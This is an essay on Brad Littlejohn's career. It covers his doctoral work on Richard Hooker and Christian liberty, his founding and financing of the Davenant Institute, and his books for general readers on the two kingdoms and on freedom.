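# Brad Littlejohn's career, from Richard Hooker scholarship to technology policy

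## The Edinburgh doctorate on Richard Hooker and Christian liberty

Brad Littlejohn, who signs his academic work W. Bradford Littlejohn, is an American Protestant scholar of the Reformation who now works on technology and family policy. He wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh on the Elizabethan theologian Richard Hooker and submitted it in 2013. That year he also founded the Davenant Trust, which works to recover older Protestant theology for present use. It became the Davenant Institute in 2017, and he led it until 2024. From 2022 to 2025 he was a fellow of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a Washington think tank that applies Jewish and Christian traditions to law, culture and politics. He has since worked at American Compass, a conservative economic policy think tank that Oren Cass founded in 2020.

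### Hooker and the quarrel over things indifferent

Hooker (1553–1600) never rose high in the Church of England. His most important post, from 1585 to 1591, was Master of the Temple, the church of London's lawyers and law students. His reputation rests on one work, the eight-book *Of the Laws of Ecclesiastical Polity*, which was unfinished when he died. In it he sided with the conformists, who defended the church's established laws and ceremonies, against the Puritans, who wanted further reform according to Scripture. Many Puritans held that God required presbyterianism, the government of the church by ministers and elders, and forbade bishops. Littlejohn told Fred Zaspel (2017), in *Interview with Dr. Bradford Littlejohn on Richard Hooker*, that Hooker looked beyond bishops and ceremonies to the question of what the Bible is for. On this view, people who assume that the Bible must settle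 every pressing question will start reading answers into it.

Both parties claimed to be defending Christian liberty, the Reformation doctrine that God alone binds a believer's conscience and that no human rule can be a condition of salvation. The Genevan reformer John Calvin divided this liberty into three parts. First, believers seeking assurance before God look beyond the law to faith. Second, freed from the law's compulsion, they obey God willingly. Third, no one is obliged before God to use or avoid "things indifferent", or adiaphora, which are outward matters that God has neither commanded nor forbidden, such as what clergy wear.

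The reformers linked this liberty to a doctrine of two kingdoms, in which God rules the conscience directly and outward life through human authorities. The church is hard to place in this scheme because it is both a body of believers known only to God and an organisation with officers, services and rules about dress.

### From a hostile review to a thesis

Littlejohn's first book was about the Mercersburg theology, a movement in the German Reformed church of nineteenth-century Pennsylvania, and he knew Hooker only from a summer of study at Oxford. Then he read *Natural Law and the Two Kingdoms* (2010), a history of the two-kingdoms doctrine by the Reformed theologian David VanDrunen, and attacked it in print. In the acknowledgements to his thesis, *The Freedom of a Christian Commonwealth* (2013), he admits that he was intemperate. VanDrunen still met him for a beer, and they had what Littlejohn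 remembers as a somewhat confusing argument about Calvin. An online circle of like-minded friends also grew out of the dispute. Littlejohn's plan to refute the book led him to the thesis, though the refutation changed a good deal along the way, and he says he learned much from the book.

Littlejohn's supervisor was Oliver O'Donovan, a theologian best known for his work on political authority. O'Donovan insisted that Littlejohn spend a Christmas break reading all eight books of the *Laws*. Littlejohn found the demand absurd because he thought the books had little to do with his topic, but they ended up becoming his topic. Joan Lockwood O'Donovan, who had written on law and authority in the English Reformation, was his second supervisor and checked his drafts for loose grammar and concepts. Littlejohn submitted the thesis on 11 November 2013, and the degree is usually dated 2014.

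### The transfer that Calvin warned against

The thesis opens with a passage that Calvin kept in every edition of his *Institutes* from 1536 onwards. In it, Calvin warns readers not to apply the gospel's teaching about spiritual liberty to civil order, as if Christians owed human laws less obedience because their consciences are free before God. Many later writers have done so anyway, and credited Calvinism with producing the liberal state.

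VanDrunen's version equates the spiritual kingdom with the institutional church, where Scripture alone rules, and the civil kingdom with the state and society, which are governed by natural law, the moral order that reason can know without revelation. Littlejohn tests this on a quarrel between two nineteenth-century American Presbyterians. James Henley Thornwell held that their denomination could not create a board to run its missions, because the Bible nowhere provides for one. Charles Hodge thought this a new popery. VanDrunen sides with Thornwell. Littlejohn sides with Hodge, and argues that the original doctrine stopped the church from adding to what people must believe or do to be saved, which a mission board does not do. Thornwell's rule, though made in the name of Christians' spiritual liberty, leaves them almost no discretion inside the church and a great deal outside it.

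Littlejohn thinks VanDrunen has drawn the line in the wrong place. For Luther, and in Littlejohn's reading for Calvin too, the line runs through each Christian's life, between standing before God and outward life among other people. Most questions of liturgy and church government belong to that outward life. He has good evidence in Calvin, who denied that any human law, civil or ecclesiastical, binds the conscience by itself, and treated rules of church order as a means of keeping the peace. By Littlejohn's own account, though, the legal historian John Witte, like VanDrunen, reads Calvin as marking off a sphere exempt from human laws.

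Littlejohn explains why the problem arose using the idea of a "clash of loyalties" from John Perry's *Pretenses of Loyalty* (2011). A medieval Catholic who obeyed the pope could in principle be sure of obeying God. The reformers denied that any human authority could declare God's will infallibly. A Protestant therefore owed obedience both to God and to a ruler who might be mistaken, and nobody could say for certain where one duty ended.

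Perry's main example is John Locke, who drew opposite conclusions from the idea of "things indifferent". In 1660 Locke defended enforced uniformity of worship, arguing that ceremonies were indifferent and therefore the magistrate's business. He later defended toleration, in part because Protestants disagreed only over indifferent matters and so had no religious reason to persecute one another. Littlejohn concludes that Locke's tolerance relied on Protestant premises that his liberal successors have forgotten.

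### How the Puritans lost the liberty they claimed

The Puritans hoped to end the clash by appealing to the Bible. Littlejohn traces the reasoning of Thomas Cartwright, the Cambridge theologian who spoke for them in a long pamphlet war of the 1570s against John Whitgift, a future archbishop of Canterbury. Cartwright reasoned that a Christian must please God in every action and can be sure of doing so only by obeying God's word, so the word must direct every action. Whitgift objected that this would cover even picking up a straw, and Cartwright agreed that it did. He held that even indifferent things are free only because God has permitted them in Scripture. He also thought that a good law leaves as little as possible to the judge, so a God who loved his church must have given it very detailed laws.

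Littlejohn argues that Cartwright ran together three meanings of "indifferent": unnecessary for salvation, neither commanded nor forbidden by the Bible, and without moral weight. Feeding the hungry is indifferent only in the first sense. Protestants don't believe it earns salvation, but the Bible commands it and nobody thinks it morally neutral. Cartwright's movement set out to free consciences from bishops, but merging these meanings gave believers more to fear, because every serious decision then needed a biblical text behind it and overlooking the text might endanger the soul.

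It had also put them under new authorities, because somebody had to interpret the texts. The Puritan radical John Penry wrote that the queen should establish in the church only what its true ministers showed her from the word of God. To conformists, this sounded like a return to papal rule.

The thesis also uses Cartwright as a stand-in for VanDrunen. Readers may well object, because Cartwright denied that a magistrate could spare a blasphemer's life, while VanDrunen wants the state to keep out of religion. Littlejohn concedes the difference but argues that both men treat church and state as separate societies under separate laws. He adds that VanDrunen's book never mentions Cartwright, although VanDrunen's research assistant, Matthew Tuininga, named Cartwright in 2012 as the most significant exponent of their doctrine.

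### Hooker's answer

Hooker begins with the liberty of institutions. Cartwright had argued that the church could not appoint holy days, because God had ordained the Sabbath and left people free on every other day. Hooker replied that the same logic would dissolve families, colleges, armies and kingdoms, since human laws exist to regulate what God has left open. He held that the church in its outward form is a society like any other, and so may make laws for its common benefit where God has given no command.

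Whitgift could have agreed with all of that. For Littlejohn, the new element is Hooker's claim that the individual conscience gains as well. If people must find a text for everything they do, Hooker wrote, Scripture becomes "a snare and a torment to weake consciences". He argued that God made human nature, including reason, and cannot be displeased when people use their judgement in matters where he has not told them otherwise. Believers may look for certainty about salvation, but in most of life a well-grounded probability is enough. Hooker thus defends reason partly by lowering the standard of proof. Littlejohn is right to stress this, because it makes the argument far less rationalist than its reputation suggests.

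That left the rules of church order which the Bible does contain. Hooker's test, Littlejohn explains, is what a law is for and whether it still works:

- If God has not disclosed the purpose of a law, as with the forbidden tree in Eden, only God can change it.
- A law with a temporary purpose lapses along with the purpose, as the ceremonial laws of the Old Testament did.
- A law with a permanent purpose stands for as long as it serves that purpose. If conditions change and it stops doing so, people may alter it, even though God himself gave it.

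Good order in the church is a permanent purpose, but the particular offices used to achieve it can change. Scripture contains everything people need for salvation, and none of that changes. Hooker compared the church's way to a path, which remains the same path whether it is covered in gravel, grass or paving.

Hooker holds that public authority must judge when a law has stopped working. Littlejohn reconciles this with the subject's freedom through Hooker's theory of consent, in which the English people act through their representatives, so a law on ceremonies is a limit they have freely set on themselves. A Puritan with friends in prison might have found this argument unconvincing, and Littlejohn concedes that Hooker took "the authoritarian side in an authoritarian age".

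Hooker's state was not secular either, since he held that the same Christ rules both church and commonwealth. Cartwright taught that Christ governs the church as redeemer but the commonwealth only as the eternal Son, creator and preserver of mankind. VanDrunen took up a distinction similar to Cartwright's and, Littlejohn notes, quietly withdrew it in a later book. Hooker thought the best commonwealth openly acknowledges Christ's rule, without trying to derive all its laws from the Bible.

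Littlejohn presents this as a promising precursor of modern liberal freedoms that remains Christian. But in discussing VanDrunen, he had asked how long a tolerant order could last among citizens who do not share its underlying theology. That question is at least as difficult for Hooker, whose commonwealth is meant to be Christian.

### Who decides what a minister wears

Clerical dress shows how the three positions differ in practice. Elizabeth required her ministers to wear a cap and a surplice, a loose white linen vestment. Between 1565 and 1567 a group of ministers fought the bishops over this rule because they associated the clothing with Catholicism, though most of them grudgingly gave way. Cartwright and Whitgift then took up the argument.

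Cartwright allowed that many of the disputed things, such as linen garments, were indifferent in themselves, but held that Christians must use them by St Paul's rules: give no offence, keep good order, build up the church and glorify God. If wearing a garment would cause a weaker believer to stumble, he thought God had forbidden it in that case. No authority in church or state could overrule that, and a Christian might be bound in conscience to refuse. Such questions were therefore to be decided by Scripture, which in practice meant by the ministers who interpreted it.

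Whitgift agreed that circumstances matter but held that those who govern the church, not private people, must judge them. In his view, once the queen has commanded the surplice, a minister who refuses it sins against her and against God, who told every soul to be subject to the higher powers (Romans 13). If obedience upsets someone, the fault lies with the person upset. Whitgift argued that the surplice builds people up because preaching does, and a minister must wear the surplice in order to preach. Littlejohn rightly calls this circular. Whitgift left the conscience free in the sense that nobody's salvation depends on dress, but he did not let ministers use their own conscience to decide whether to wear the surplice.

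At one point he went further and suggested that white clothing might remind people of angels. Cartwright seized on this, arguing that if the garment really made people holier, it was no longer indifferent and the church would have to require it.

Hooker also appeals to the angels, and he replies that kings and judges dress for solemn occasions without anyone thinking less of the occasion. A surplice can likewise move people to reverence without conveying grace as a sacrament does, so it can be useful and still be open to change. He observes that Aaron's priests could have worn many kinds of attire if God had not prescribed one. God's command obliged them to wear it, but the clothing remained indifferent in itself.

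On Littlejohn's reading, Hooker lets public authority decide by law, and holds that no such law affects a person's standing with God. But Hooker also wants ministers to wear the surplice because they have seen decent reasons for it. Littlejohn notes that Hooker seldom cites Romans 13, the conformists' favourite text. Yet Hooker's position has the same practical result as Whitgift's, since a minister who weighs the reasons and remains unconvinced must still wear the surplice.

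### The book and its critics

Eerdmans published the revised thesis as *The Peril and Promise of Christian Liberty* (2017). Peter Sedgwick (2017) reviewed it for the *Church Times* in *The Perils and Promise of Christian Liberty*. He found that the book was essentially the original thesis, expanded and redirected towards debates within the American church. He praised its patient reading of Hooker and called Littlejohn a brilliant young scholar.

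Sedgwick also placed the book in a long argument among historians. Torrance Kirby holds that Hooker was a Reformed theologian, while Peter Lake holds that he broke with the Calvinism of his church in favour of a more sacramental theology and so became the first Anglican. Sedgwick counts Littlejohn as "very much a Kirby man", which is fair, although the thesis accepts part of Lake's case. Littlejohn argues there that, for Hooker, ceremonies have spiritual value and help believers to grow in holiness, but never improve their standing before God.

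He concedes less to A. J. Joyce, who sees Hooker as contemptuous of the Puritans and doubts that he meant to win them over. Littlejohn answers that a writer can attack errors in the hope of reconciliation, and that one passage Joyce treats as outrageous parody closely paraphrases Cartwright's words.

The last chapter discusses Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, the absence of interference, and positive liberty, the power to direct one's own life. In an excerpt published by Mars Hill Audio, Littlejohn draws on O'Donovan to argue that choice depends on limits. Someone without limits would have no reason to prefer one course to another, and could only do nothing or act at random. On this account, authority gives people something definite to act on. Littlejohn later reworked these ideas in books for general readers.

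Dallas Gingles of Southern Methodist University, reviewing *The Peril and Promise of Christian Liberty* (2017) in *Reading Religion*, left the history to specialists and judged the book an admirable success as political theology. He also set out the main objection to the doctrine of Christian liberty, which is that if freedom is inward, a tyrant cannot take it away, so there is no urgent need to remove the tyrant. Littlejohn admits in the book that many modern theologians reject the doctrine for this reason, as political quietism that breeds complacency about injustice. He cannot easily dismiss the charge, because he himself called Whitgift's idea of the conscience passive and quietist.

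He replies that Hooker's inward freedom has "potentially revolutionary political implications". If laws about outward things are human and provisional, people can ask whether they are good laws, and Hooker invites that question by giving reasons for them. Gingles highlights the role of charity, explaining that people who are sure of their standing with God can risk a difficult judgement for their neighbour's sake.

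This is a more convincing argument against complacency than against inaction. Hooker favours keeping existing church law unless a critic can show a clear divine command, an invincible argument from reason or a notable public harm. How revolutionary the doctrine is depends on how often critics can meet that standard, and Hooker thought the Puritans never had.

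## Founding and leading the Davenant Institute, 2013 to 2024

By the autumn of 2013 the online circle that grew out of Littlejohn's quarrel with VanDrunen had a board, a bank account and a name. Littlejohn tells the story in *A Decade of Davenant*, an anniversary essay he wrote for the institute's journal, Ad Fontes, in September 2023. He is frank about his mistakes, but the essay ends with a request for donations, and the institute also published most of the other evidence. Outside assessments are scarce, and the best check on the institute's account is its tax filings, which ProPublica's *Davenant Institute Inc* collects from 2013 to 2024.

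### From an email list to a plan

Littlejohn was working through VanDrunen's book on his blog when a commenter named Peter Escalante refuted his arguments. Littlejohn often argued on blogs but was not used to losing. Escalante and a friend, Steven Wedgeworth, had been quietly advising young Protestants online for some time. Some were drawn to Roman Catholicism or Eastern Orthodoxy. Others wanted a Reformed politics that was neither secular liberalism nor theonomy, the view that the civil laws of the Old Testament should govern modern states.

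After the VanDrunen argument, the two men set up an email list called Reformed Irenics. The Davenant Institute defines irenic theology as the pursuit of peace through reasoned argument, including spirited debate. Littlejohn later heard that the early discussion on the list was mostly about how wrong he was. He scorned the first invitation to join but accepted the second because he had been reading Hooker by then.

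He found the list a better intellectual home than Edinburgh. Early in his studies he had asked a former graduate student for a paper on a subject they both studied, and the man had refused because he might publish it. Littlejohn came to think many academics hoarded what they knew, or buried it in jargon and obscure journals to improve their job prospects. On the list, graduate students argued freely with professors, pastors and a few journalists and businessmen, and he practiced explaining his research to people who might use it.

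One winter day, while walking through Holyrood Park in Edinburgh, Littlejohn thought of founding an institution to keep this going. The following spring, his supervisor, O'Donovan, took questions at a small conference for graduate students and told one of them that the academy had become "a very poor home for the work of theology". He said that anyone called to the academy should do their best there, but that God would open other avenues and they should seize the chance when it came. Littlejohn took this as a word from God to him, confirming the plan he already had.

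### Fifteen men and a legacy

Littlejohn's parents offered a rental cabin they owned in the Blue Ridge foothills of South Carolina. He invited Torrance Kirby, the historian whose reading of Hooker had shaped his own, to speak there, offering travel costs but no fee, and Kirby accepted within three hours. In mid-June 2013 fifteen men, most of them in their twenties, spent three days on talks and discussion and slept mostly on the floor. Few of them had met in person before. Their sessions covered topics including natural law, Hooker on liberty, and gay marriage. Kirby told the organisers to make it an annual event and publish the papers next time, and they did both.

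By then Littlejohn was moving to Moscow, Idaho, to work as an investment adviser alongside his father. On 9 September 2013 the two opened a bank account and signed the articles of incorporation at a lawyer's office. His father became treasurer, and still jokes that he agreed only because he expected nothing to come of it. Escalante was vice-president and Wedgeworth was secretary.

Littlejohn's grandfather had just died and left him a sum that seemed enormous at the time. The seed funding came to $180,000 and lasted until mid-2018. By then, according to ProPublica's figures, the organisation had taken in about $488,000, including about $278,000 in gifts and $161,000 from its programmes. If the seed money came in as gifts, it made up nearly two thirds of them and more than a third of all income.

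Littlejohn would have liked to name the organization after Hooker, but the slang meaning of "hooker" ruled that out. He chose John Davenant (1572–1640), a Cambridge professor who later became bishop of Salisbury. Davenant was a delegate to the Synod of Dort, which ruled on a Reformed dispute over predestination. He was both Reformed and Anglican, and Littlejohn admired his efforts to make peace by examining disagreements closely instead of staying vague about them. The organization was first called the Davenant Trust, following British usage, but Americans took "trust" to mean a body that gave money away, and several wrote in to apply for funding. It became the Davenant Institute in 2017.

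### A debate, a Latin course and a house

In November 2013 Peter Leithart, an old mentor of Littlejohn's, wrote in the magazine *First Things* that Protestantism should end, though the Reformation was not over. He wanted Protestants to become what he called Reformational Catholics. Littlejohn agreed that the reformers had a small-c catholic vision, but he did not think Protestants could shed the reformers' doctrines. The Trust paid for a debate on "The Future of Protestantism" at Biola University, near Los Angeles, on 28 April 2014. Leithart debated Carl Trueman, a church historian, and Fred Sanders, a Biola theologian, and Escalante moderated.

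By Littlejohn's account, thousands watched live and many thousands more watched later. Trueman and Sanders soon joined the advisory board. Littlejohn also used the evening to present the Trust's mission of making early Protestant theology, ethics and law available to present-day Christians. Even then, its aims included "civic participation" as well as church leadership. The audience did not become donors, however. ProPublica records gifts of $14,751 in 2014 and $1,280 in the first half of 2015.

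The second summer conference, in June 2014, was about finding a middle way between Dutch neo-Calvinism, which Littlejohn thought too eager to transform the world, and VanDrunen's two-kingdoms theology, which he thought too ready to withdraw from it. The speakers included Tuininga, VanDrunen's former research assistant.

That autumn the Dutch church historian Herman Selderhuis suggested that the Trust teach Latin online. Most seminaries didn't teach it, and existing courses rarely prepared students for the abbreviations and marginal notes in the early printed books that Reformation scholars have to read. The Davenant Latin Institute opened in 2015 with a three-year programme. Its growth stalled when competitors entered the market, but the Trust had learned how to run online classes.

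The institute's most expensive venture began in June 2015, when the cabin where it held its conferences was about to go on sale. Littlejohn wanted the cabin for a residential study centre modelled on L'Abri, the American pastor Francis Schaeffer's community in Switzerland. Alastair Roberts, who led the 2017 summer courses, described the idea in Patheos' *Davenant House* (2017), an interview by a friend of Littlejohn's. Students came for ten days or five weeks. They read, prayed, ate and worked the land together because Roberts thought people learn wisdom by living with others as well as from books.

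Roberts added that the Trust had "readily raised" the funds, but the filings suggest that it borrowed nearly all of them. Its debts rose from nothing in June 2015 to $303,241 in June 2016, when its assets exceeded them by only $2,660. Littlejohn calls the purchase "clearly a stupid thing to do", though he is glad of it in hindsight.

For three years the house was expensive to maintain and little used outside the summer. The institute put it up for sale in 2018 but found no buyer. That November Littlejohn texted Michael Hughes, who worked for the student ministry InterVarsity and had his own donors. The donors agreed to keep supporting Hughes in South Carolina, and he moved there with his family in 2019 to run the house. Colin Redemer, the institute's first outside employee, had also come from InterVarsity with his own donors, in 2017. The institute could hardly have afforded staff without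 such arrangements.

The institute later bought neighbouring land and a second house, and by 2023 the site covered 75 acres and could sleep almost forty people. Littlejohn called Davenant House the "beating heart" of the institute's mission. A later director, Wyatt Graham, announced the sale of all the properties in *Saying Goodbye to Davenant House* and said the institute wanted a site nearer a major airport and a theological library.

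### Old books and new classes

The press launched a series of short guides in the autumn of 2016, along with *Ad Fontes*, then a small monthly magazine. The project closest to Littlejohn's thesis was a modernised edition of Hooker's *Laws*, whose Elizabethan prose is difficult for most readers. The journal's index of his articles, Ad Fontes' *Brad Littlejohn*, includes a sample from February 2017, in which Hooker defends festival days against Cartwright. In April 2024 the journal ran an extract on the sacraments from the introduction to a forthcoming Hooker volume.

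The press had its best day in early 2018. Truman State University Press had given up on selling its last 1,200 or so copies of the Peter Martyr Library, ten volumes by the Italian reformer Peter Martyr Vermigli. Kirby persuaded it to give the institute the books and the copyrights. Littlejohn offered the books on Facebook for less than half the usual price of about $50, and sold about one a minute from late morning until nightfall. Three sets went to an underground seminary in China, which had to smuggle them in from Taiwan. The income was modest, since ProPublica lists the institute's net inventory sales as $9,194 for the whole year to June 2018.

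By that summer the seed money had run out and the institute was close to failing. It recovered through new gifts and, in part, through teaching. In July 2019 Littlejohn met Michael Lynch, a historian of theology, in a pub in Annapolis. Lynch was teaching at a Christian high school because, like many scholars in the network, he had not found a university post. Littlejohn blamed the job market, which he considered barren, at least for white evangelical men.

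The two came up with Davenant Hall. A teacher would propose a course on classic theological texts, the institute would advertise it, and if enough people signed up, the class would meet weekly on Zoom. Most of the fee went to the teacher. The first term drew 37 registrations, and by the following summer there were almost 100.

The pandemic then moved every university online, and Littlejohn and Redemer reckoned that students would soon ask why they were paying full price for a video call. In the summer of 2020 they announced a master's degree, the M.Litt. in Classical Protestantism. It required 72 credits, consisted almost entirely of reading primary sources, and cost a small fraction of a conventional degree. Four students enrolled that autumn, and three years later the first of them was about to graduate. Most of Davenant Hall's students were still pastors, teachers and other professionals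 taking a course now and then. The filings do not separate the Hall's fees from other programme income, but the total rose steeply after 2019 (in dollars):

| Year ending | Total revenue | Gifts | Programme income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 102,795 | 63,390 | 38,888 | 117,247 |
| June 2019 | 150,254 | 111,635 | 10,004 | 146,875 |
| June 2020 | 300,699 | 238,064 | 62,635 | 217,847 |
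| June 2021 | 363,828 | 259,537 | 104,302 | 295,287 |
| June 2022 | 989,164 | 860,225 | 120,388 | 473,697 |
| June 2023 | 720,053 | 376,126 | 245,587 | 742,931 |
| June 2024 | 1,263,787 | 850,972 | 229,626 | 935,548 |

Gifts still paid for most of the work, and the sharp increase in 2022 coincided with fundraising for the land. The filings list no pay for Littlejohn until the year ending June 2022, when he received $12,000. Redemer had earned $50,000 two years earlier.

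### Teaching elsewhere

For most of this time Littlejohn ran the institute while holding other jobs. During the Davenant Trust years he taught philosophy for Moody Bible Institute, according to a speaker's note at WordMP3, a site for recorded talks. When he moved to Patrick Henry College in Virginia, Marjorie Pratt (2018) reported in *Faculty Spotlight* that the course had been an introduction to philosophy at Moody's campus in Spokane, Washington. At Patrick Henry he was a visiting professor of political philosophy, filling in for a colleague on sabbatical. He had hoped to meet donors in the Washington, D.C., area but had almost no time to look for them. Pratt also noted that Hooker's writings had led him from conservative Presbyterianism to a "Hookerian brand of Reformational Anglicanism".

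He also taught at Bethlehem College and Seminary, but does not say when. *Dr Brad Littlejohn*, a profile that the British college Union School of Theology published while he was still president, adds that he had been headmaster of Loudoun Classical School in Virginia. The school opened in the autumn of 2019, according to Hannah Gaschler's *Why alumna Grace Weitz founded Loudoun Classical School* (2024), so he must have been headmaster after that. When the school advertised for a headmaster in Society for Classical Learning's *Headmaster* (2025), it gave his name for informal enquiries.

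In March 2022 he left a job at the Edmund Burke Foundation and began working full-time at the institute, while also holding a part-time fellowship at EPPC. His courses at Davenant Hall included one in autumn 2023 on natural law and the authority of Scripture.

### How wide was the tent?

Samuel James, an editor at the evangelical publisher Crossway, reviewed the institute's book *People of the Promise* for Christianity Today in *A Crash Course on Being a Protestant Today* (2017). The book is a collection of essays on the church by ten Reformed writers, with "mere Protestant" in its subtitle. James found the essays learned and readable, and welcomed the institute's work as good for all Protestants, but he complained that the book hardly engaged with other Protestant traditions.

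James singled out Littlejohn's chapter, in which Littlejohn argues that almost every citizen in Luther's world belonged to the church, so its outward affairs were properly the ruler's concern. Littlejohn criticises the Anabaptists, the radical reformers who wanted a church of committed believers separate from the state, without quoting any of their modern heirs. James found this "a bit slippery" because it treated one of the deepest disagreements in Protestantism as a historical footnote. The objection is a good one, because Baptists are a large part of American Protestantism, and an argument that starts from a society where nearly everyone belongs to the church has the same weakness as Hooker's Christian commonwealth.

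The institute also had to decide how far to extend its peaceable approach. In the spring of 2023 it announced a book of interviews on the coronation of Charles III, then cancelled it the next day after supporters pointed out that one interviewee, the theologian John Milbank, backed same-sex unions and wanted churches to bless them. In *A Statement on Moral Orthodoxy and Editorial Policy*, the institute apologised to the interviewees and said that its editors had not known Milbank's views. It would still talk to people like him on podcasts and occasionally in the journal, but it considered books weightier and wanted the six to eight it published each year to present a coherent position. It denied giving in to a Twitter mob. The policy fits a confessional publisher's purpose, though the book was about monarchy and ceremony, subjects on which the institute conceded that Milbank had valuable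 things to say.

### Resignation and succession

In his anniversary essay, Littlejohn wrote that he was proudest that he and his colleagues had stayed friends despite hard words between them. Four months later, on 22 January 2024, he sent the board his resignation. In the Davenant Institute's announcement, *Leadership Transition and the Next Ten Years* (2024), he called it "the right thing at the right time" and, for his family, probably long overdue. He agreed to help with the transition for three to six months.

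The institute said he was leaving it on a firm footing, partly because of a new grant from the Lilly Endowment, a large American funder of religious work. Cause IQ's *Davenant Institute* lists the grant as $440,000. If all of it counted towards the year to June 2024, it made up about half of that year's gifts, so the record revenue is weaker evidence of regular support than it seems.

Redemer became executive director on 8 February, and the board accepted his resignation on 19 April. The Davenant Institute (2024) said that he and the board shared a mission but differed on how best to achieve it, and gave no details. Nathan Johnson, the provost of Davenant Hall, took over temporarily. Trueman, one of the Biola debaters, joined the board of directors.

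After a search, the board chose Graham, who had served on it and had run The Gospel Coalition Canada, an evangelical network. He held the post when the institute sold Davenant House. Jady Koch, the rector of an Anglican parish in Hillsdale, Michigan, later became president. In the institute's *Announcing our new president, Jady Koch*, the chairman, Scott Pryor, noted that Littlejohn had first recruited him to the board.

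## Books on the two kingdoms and freedom for general readers

While he ran the institute, Littlejohn also wrote for general readers. By December 2024 he had written or edited nineteen books, according to Anchoring Truths' *Rightful Understanding of Freedom with Dr. Brad Littlejohn* (2024). *Richard Hooker: A Companion to His Life and Work* (2015) introduces Hooker to newcomers. *Richard Hooker and Reformed Orthodoxy* (2017), which he edited with Scott Kindred-Barnes, collects essays by specialists. In *Why Do Protestants Convert?* (2023), he and the pastor Chris Castaldo ask why some Protestants become Roman Catholics. He has also been general editor of a series on the Mercersburg theology. He gives his general account of freedom in two short books, *The Two Kingdoms* (2017) and *Called to Freedom* (2025).

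### A map with a third dimension

Davenant Press published *The Two Kingdoms: A Guide for the Perplexed* in April 2017. Littlejohn had worked out much of the 118-page book online. His earlier series of the same title, published by Political Theology, covered the doctrine's history in six parts, one more than he had planned. In 2015 he wrote posts for Reformation21, a Reformed website, on what the doctrine meant for pastors, church unity, politics and money. The first of these posts ended with a passage that later appeared in the book and is quoted in The Irresponsible Reader's *The Two Kingdoms*.

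In that first post, Reformation21's *Simul Justus et Peccator*, Littlejohn describes the earthly kingdom as covering a whole map and the spiritual kingdom as a third dimension, the relation to God that rises from every point on it. The earthly kingdom therefore includes a church's budget meeting as well as the grocery store. People often picture the two kingdoms instead as separate territories on the map, with the church on one side of a border and the state on the other.

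In *Two Kingdoms, One King*, a later essay for Logos, Littlejohn prefers Luther's other phrase, "two governments", because the doctrine describes two ways in which Christ rules. Civil authorities can make laws at their discretion and punish people who break them, while pastors can only proclaim what Scripture teaches. Churches are still subject to civil laws such as fire codes.

### Against VanDrunen and the neo-Calvinists

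Littlejohn had defended this reading of the reformers against VanDrunen in his thesis. In the last part of the Political Theology series, he considers the obvious reply that VanDrunen's version seems to offer more freedom, because it protects an actual institution and its worship, while Littlejohn's protects only the conscience.

Littlejohn answers that the Puritans who held a view like VanDrunen's wanted the state to leave the church alone so that nobody could vary its worship, and expected the magistrate to suppress any other form. Cartwright's ideal of detailed law also left them with two bad options. Either God cared too little about the state to give it detailed laws, or the Bible contained such laws and rulers should enforce them.

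Littlejohn admits that VanDrunen rejects both conclusions, but says VanDrunen still accepts their premise, that God has fixed the church's constitution. This argument against VanDrunen is incomplete, because someone can believe that God legislated in detail for the church and left the state to human judgement, without thinking any less of the state.

The two men also agree on more than their quarrel suggests. In *The Two Kingdoms and the Social Order*, VanDrunen describes Christians in politics as agents of God's care for the present world, not of its redemption. He bases this on God's covenant with Noah after the flood, which Littlejohn also uses in his Logos essay.

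They differ more sharply over whether government may concern itself with religion. In The Aquila Report, Littlejohn accuses VanDrunen of trying to make a theological case for "proceduralist liberalism", in which the state keeps fair rules and takes no side on religion. Littlejohn thinks a good ruler cares about promoting true religion but never compels belief. When a reader of the Political Theology series asked what that meant, he replied, "even I'm not quite sure what I mean". He gave the example of European countries that combine an official church with freedom of religion, and added that the church was livelier in America than in Britain, where it had official support.

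The neo-Calvinists, followers of the Dutch theologian and statesman Abraham Kuyper, want to transform every area of society by basing it on a Christian worldview. Littlejohn agrees that Christ rules everything but thinks they expect too much of politics. In *Two Kingdoms Politics*, Littlejohn (2015) argues that even when rulers do God's will, no one can point to their laws and institutions and say that the kingdom has arrived.

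His Reformation21 post *Two-Kingdoms Economics* applies this to money. He argues that the Old Testament laws on the sabbath year may offer insight into debt relief today but are not a direct prescription. Christians should attack economic injustice because it violates the order of creation, he says, but they should not expect a market to run on the self-sacrifice of the cross. He also rejects the view of some two-kingdoms writers that deacons should help only church members, pointing out that Calvin's deacons in Geneva ran a hospital that served as a general welfare institution.

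Brian Collins, who reviewed the book on his blog, thought Littlejohn had shown "conclusively" that the reformers did not divide the kingdoms between church and state. But Collins (2017), in *More on Littlejohn and Two Kingdoms Theology*, sided with the Puritans on worship and said he could reach the useful applications without the doctrine. The second objection is awkward for a guide that promises practical help. Littlejohn's best answer is in the Logos essay, where he says the doctrine can "take the pressure off". People who believe that their salvation does not depend on politics can accept being unsure and sometimes wrong about it.

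Kyle Dillon, a Presbyterian minister, raised a more serious problem in the magazine Mere Orthodoxy. Christians usually take "things indifferent" to be matters in which believers may follow their own consciences. As Dillon reads Littlejohn, authorities may command any conduct in such matters as long as they do not make it a condition of salvation, so a doctrine of liberty ends up "licensing rather than limiting" the authorities. Littlejohn had written of a "creative tension" between the ruler's right to command and the individual's right to judge when the ruler has gone too far. Dillon asked why this was not a contradiction.

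Littlejohn gives a historical reply in his earlier series. Once Protestants treated rules about worship as indifferent, rulers had to justify them by charity and usefulness, and during the seventeenth century both came to favour toleration. This explains how the doctrine could eventually lead to freedom, but the doctrine would not have helped a dissenter whose ruler still thought uniformity useful.

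### Three kinds of freedom

B&H Academic published *Called to Freedom: Retrieving Christian Liberty in an Age of License* on 15 January 2025. Much of the book is about people who cannot live as they mean to even though nobody is commanding them, whereas the Elizabethan quarrel was about what an authority may command.

Littlejohn defines freedom as "the capacity for meaningful action", according to *Are You Free?*, a review in Religion & Liberty Online by Gene Edward Veith, a former provost of Patrick Henry College. Littlejohn adds two contrasts to Berlin's distinction between negative and positive liberty, which he had discussed in *The Peril and Promise of Christian Liberty*. The first is between an individual's freedom and a community's freedom to order its common life, which can conflict, as when a church limits what its members may teach. The second is between outward freedom of action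 and inward freedom of thought, which can survive under a tyrant.

He then distinguishes three kinds of freedom:

- Spiritual freedom is the reformers' Christian liberty, which people receive through faith.
- Moral freedom is the ability to master one's desires and do the good one wants to do. Christians gain it gradually through the Holy Spirit, though unbelievers can have some of it through self-discipline.
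- Political freedom is self-government under law, by communities as well as individuals.

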